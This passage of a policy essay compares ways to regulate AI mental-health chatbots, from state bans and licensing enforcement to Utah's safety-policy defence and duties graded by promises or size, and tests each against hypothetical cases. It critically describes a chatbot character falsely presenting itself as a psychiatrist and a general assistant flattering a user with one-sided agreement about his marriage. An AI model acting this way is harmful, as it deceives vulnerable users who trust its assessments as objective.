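The veto stopped the bill, but other states have adopted the idea. Moen finds that Rhode Island copied the structure of the Illinois Act almost word for word in June 2026 and that Vermont passed its own version the same month. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. But Moen describes Tennessee's law as one sentence on advertising, so a company could comply with it and still sell Joan's app there.

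This proposal would stop Dr Vance from offering assessments. It would apply to Neil's assistant only if a state defined therapy broadly enough to include talking about a relationship, and that definition would also cover Joan's app and most helpful conversations. Supporters could answer that Joan should do the same exercises with a therapist. That might be better for her if she could find one, but the Office of Senator Steve Padilla acknowledges in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers.

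The other route is to enforce existing licensing laws, which California's hospital and medical associations say already prohibit AI psychotherapy. In a 2024 letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the American Psychological Association saw a "compelling legal argument" for also applying to chatbots the prohibitions on unqualified people calling themselves psychologists.

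Stricter enforcement of existing law would probably be enough in Dr Vance's case if Pennsylvania wins its suit against Character Technologies. Such enforcement could be worse for Joan than a new statute, because an older definition as broad as New York's describes her app exactly. More investigators would find more characters like Dr Vance, since anyone can search for the word "psychiatrist". They could not find Neil's conversation by searching, and a test account that asked the assistant one question about a partner's phone might get a good answer.

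### Permission in return for a safety policy

Utah's alternative suits products like Joan's app. It gives companies a legal defence if they file a safety policy and follow it. The app's maker could describe the exercises, involve therapists in reviewing them and test for the drift that Madad reports. The label is awkward, though, because the company would have to certify that its product is a mental health chatbot while telling customers that it is not therapy. Both statements could be true, but a lawyer would worry about them appearing together in court.

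The maker of Neil's assistant would have no reason to file a policy with Utah, because the state is unlikely to accuse it of unlicensed practice. If it had filed one and kept its promises, Neil might have been better off, because the policy must explain how the company puts users' safety ahead of engagement. But Utah does not check the quality of the policies it receives. The company behind Dr Vance would not benefit much from filing either, because an honest policy would have to describe a false psychiatrist.

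Outside checks could make permission more meaningful. WilmerHale reports that two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, have made California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with an official framework for auditing AI that includes independent verification organisations. Such an organisation could give an assistant both Neil's and Helen's accounts of the marriage, then check whether it agreed with each of them. Nothing suggests that verifiers will have to do this, and a company would probably not volunteer for a test it expected to fail.

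### Responsibility graded by what a product promises

Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, propose that a chatbot's duties should grow with the benefit it guarantees. They interviewed 24 experts in health technology, ethics, policy and clinical care, and read more than 100 policy documents. They recruited the experts largely from their own networks and deliberately left out users. Their guidance is for designers, but a legislature could borrow much of it.

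The scheme classifies products by whether they guarantee relief to people with a particular condition or only promise to make generally healthy people feel better. It also considers how much responsibility the maker takes for delivering the "active ingredient", the proven mechanism that produces the benefit. A chatbot validated in clinical trials resembles an over-the-counter drug. One that guarantees effective treatment, or a referral to someone who can provide it, resembles a primary care provider. A product that contains a proven ingredient but guarantees no result is like a nutritional supplement, and one that guides people through exercises on the same terms is like a yoga teacher.

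The experts ranked the risks differently for each type. For products that guarantee relief, they prioritized safety, effectiveness and equal access. For supplements and yoga teachers, they worried less about effectiveness and more about people using them in place of clinical care or friends, or forming an overly optimistic view of mental illness.

Joan's app belongs in the lighter categories, although the paper is inconsistent about which one. Its diagram uses an unvalidated chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy as an example of a supplement, but its text describes such a tool as more like a yoga teacher. The main risks are the same for both categories, so the app's maker would have to describe the method honestly, watch for customers who were avoiding a doctor and handle crises properly. One psychiatric nurse also warned that therapy bots might worsen obsessive thinking in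 people with undiagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder, so exercises that help Joan could harm another customer.

Dr Vance would fail because offering a psychiatric assessment puts the character in the class with the heaviest duties, and its maker has no clinician, no evidence and no reliable way to refer Carla to anyone. The company could comply by no longer offering the assessment, which would be the right result for Carla.

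Neil's assistant shows the limits of the scheme. Cooper and colleagues treat ordinary ChatGPT, when people use it to relax, as a tool with no stated active ingredient. None of the experts considered such tools responsibly designed, and several compared them to social media, whose makers also failed to understand why people kept coming back. But the scheme bases a company's duties on its promises, so it gives little guidance when the company promises nothing. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that conversations with one tool may turn from everyday matters to thoughts of self-harm in a moment, and they leave the problem to future research.

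It does propose minimum criteria for any tool "intended for, or capable of being used for" well-being support, and "capable of" would cover Neil's assistant. Evaluators would check how well the tool handles suicidal thoughts and other crises, redirects people who need different care and explains its limits. One social worker wanted chatbots to notice "extreme behavior in any direction" over three to five interactions in a row. Neil's messages would probably show this by the end of the first week. But to notice it, the assistant would have to judge his state of mind, and Illinois forbids licensed clinicians to let AI do that.

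Another interviewee described talking to a new patient's family and friends at the start of counselling to learn what support the patient has. One call to Helen or to Neil's brother might have ended the episode. A general-purpose assistant cannot make that call without betraying Neil's confidence, and few people would want an assistant that did so.

Most of the experts held adults responsible for their own choices, including overuse, once the maker had given them honest information. This standard works acceptably for Joan, who knows what she is buying. It fails for Neil, because he believes he is getting an objective opinion, and he could not tell from a warning on the screen which replies were flattery.

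The experts also disagreed about whether large benefits for many users can justify severe harm to a few. One who thought they might cited lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder, which by her estimate causes a serious and sometimes fatal skin reaction in about one patient in 1,000. Another asked whether a child's death was acceptable because a chatbot was fine for most people. The drug comparison is somewhat too favourable to chatbots, because a prescriber warns each patient about the rash and can stop the drug, whereas nobody warned Neil or was watching him. Scale matters too, since at that rate a chatbot with 100 million users would cause 100,000 serious injuries.

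### Duties that come with size

A legislature could ignore purposes and promises and put duties on every chatbot above a certain size. The full version of this idea has no obvious sponsor, and Gluck and Fryc sort the year's bills by their provisions, such as crisis protocols, without treating size as the main dividing line. Parts of it appear in JCOTS's proposal to treat companions and general-purpose products alike, and in California's SB 1119, which gives smaller companies more time for their audits.

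Such a rule would cover Neil's assistant without anyone having to decide whether it provides therapy, but its effect on him would depend on the duty it imposed. Crisis protocols alone would not help him. A broader duty could require accurate answers. *California's next AI chatbots fight* (Axios, 2025) reports that critics of a children's chatbot bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, said it would have done this and made companies and regulators the arbiters of fact. An accuracy duty would not have helped Neil much anyway, because the assistant could not check what Helen had told the doctor. A duty to test for one-sided agreement would have been more useful, since a regulator could apply it without investigating Helen.

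Engineers would also need time to meet the simpler duties. In 2025, Madad tested four models on 17 scenarios. They detected between 11.8% and 44.8% of the crises, and he recommended adding fixed rules that send users in crisis to human help. Newer models have probably improved, but his result is a good reason to test the finished product instead of accepting a company's description of its protocol.

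The threshold needs to be set with care. Joan's app would probably fall below it, which would spare a small company the cost of audits but leave her with whatever protection other laws provide. Dr Vance's platform could fall on either side. Character.AI had millions of users but charged little, so a revenue threshold might miss a platform that a user threshold would include. A small companion app for lonely people would fall below either threshold, even if it constantly agreed with its users.
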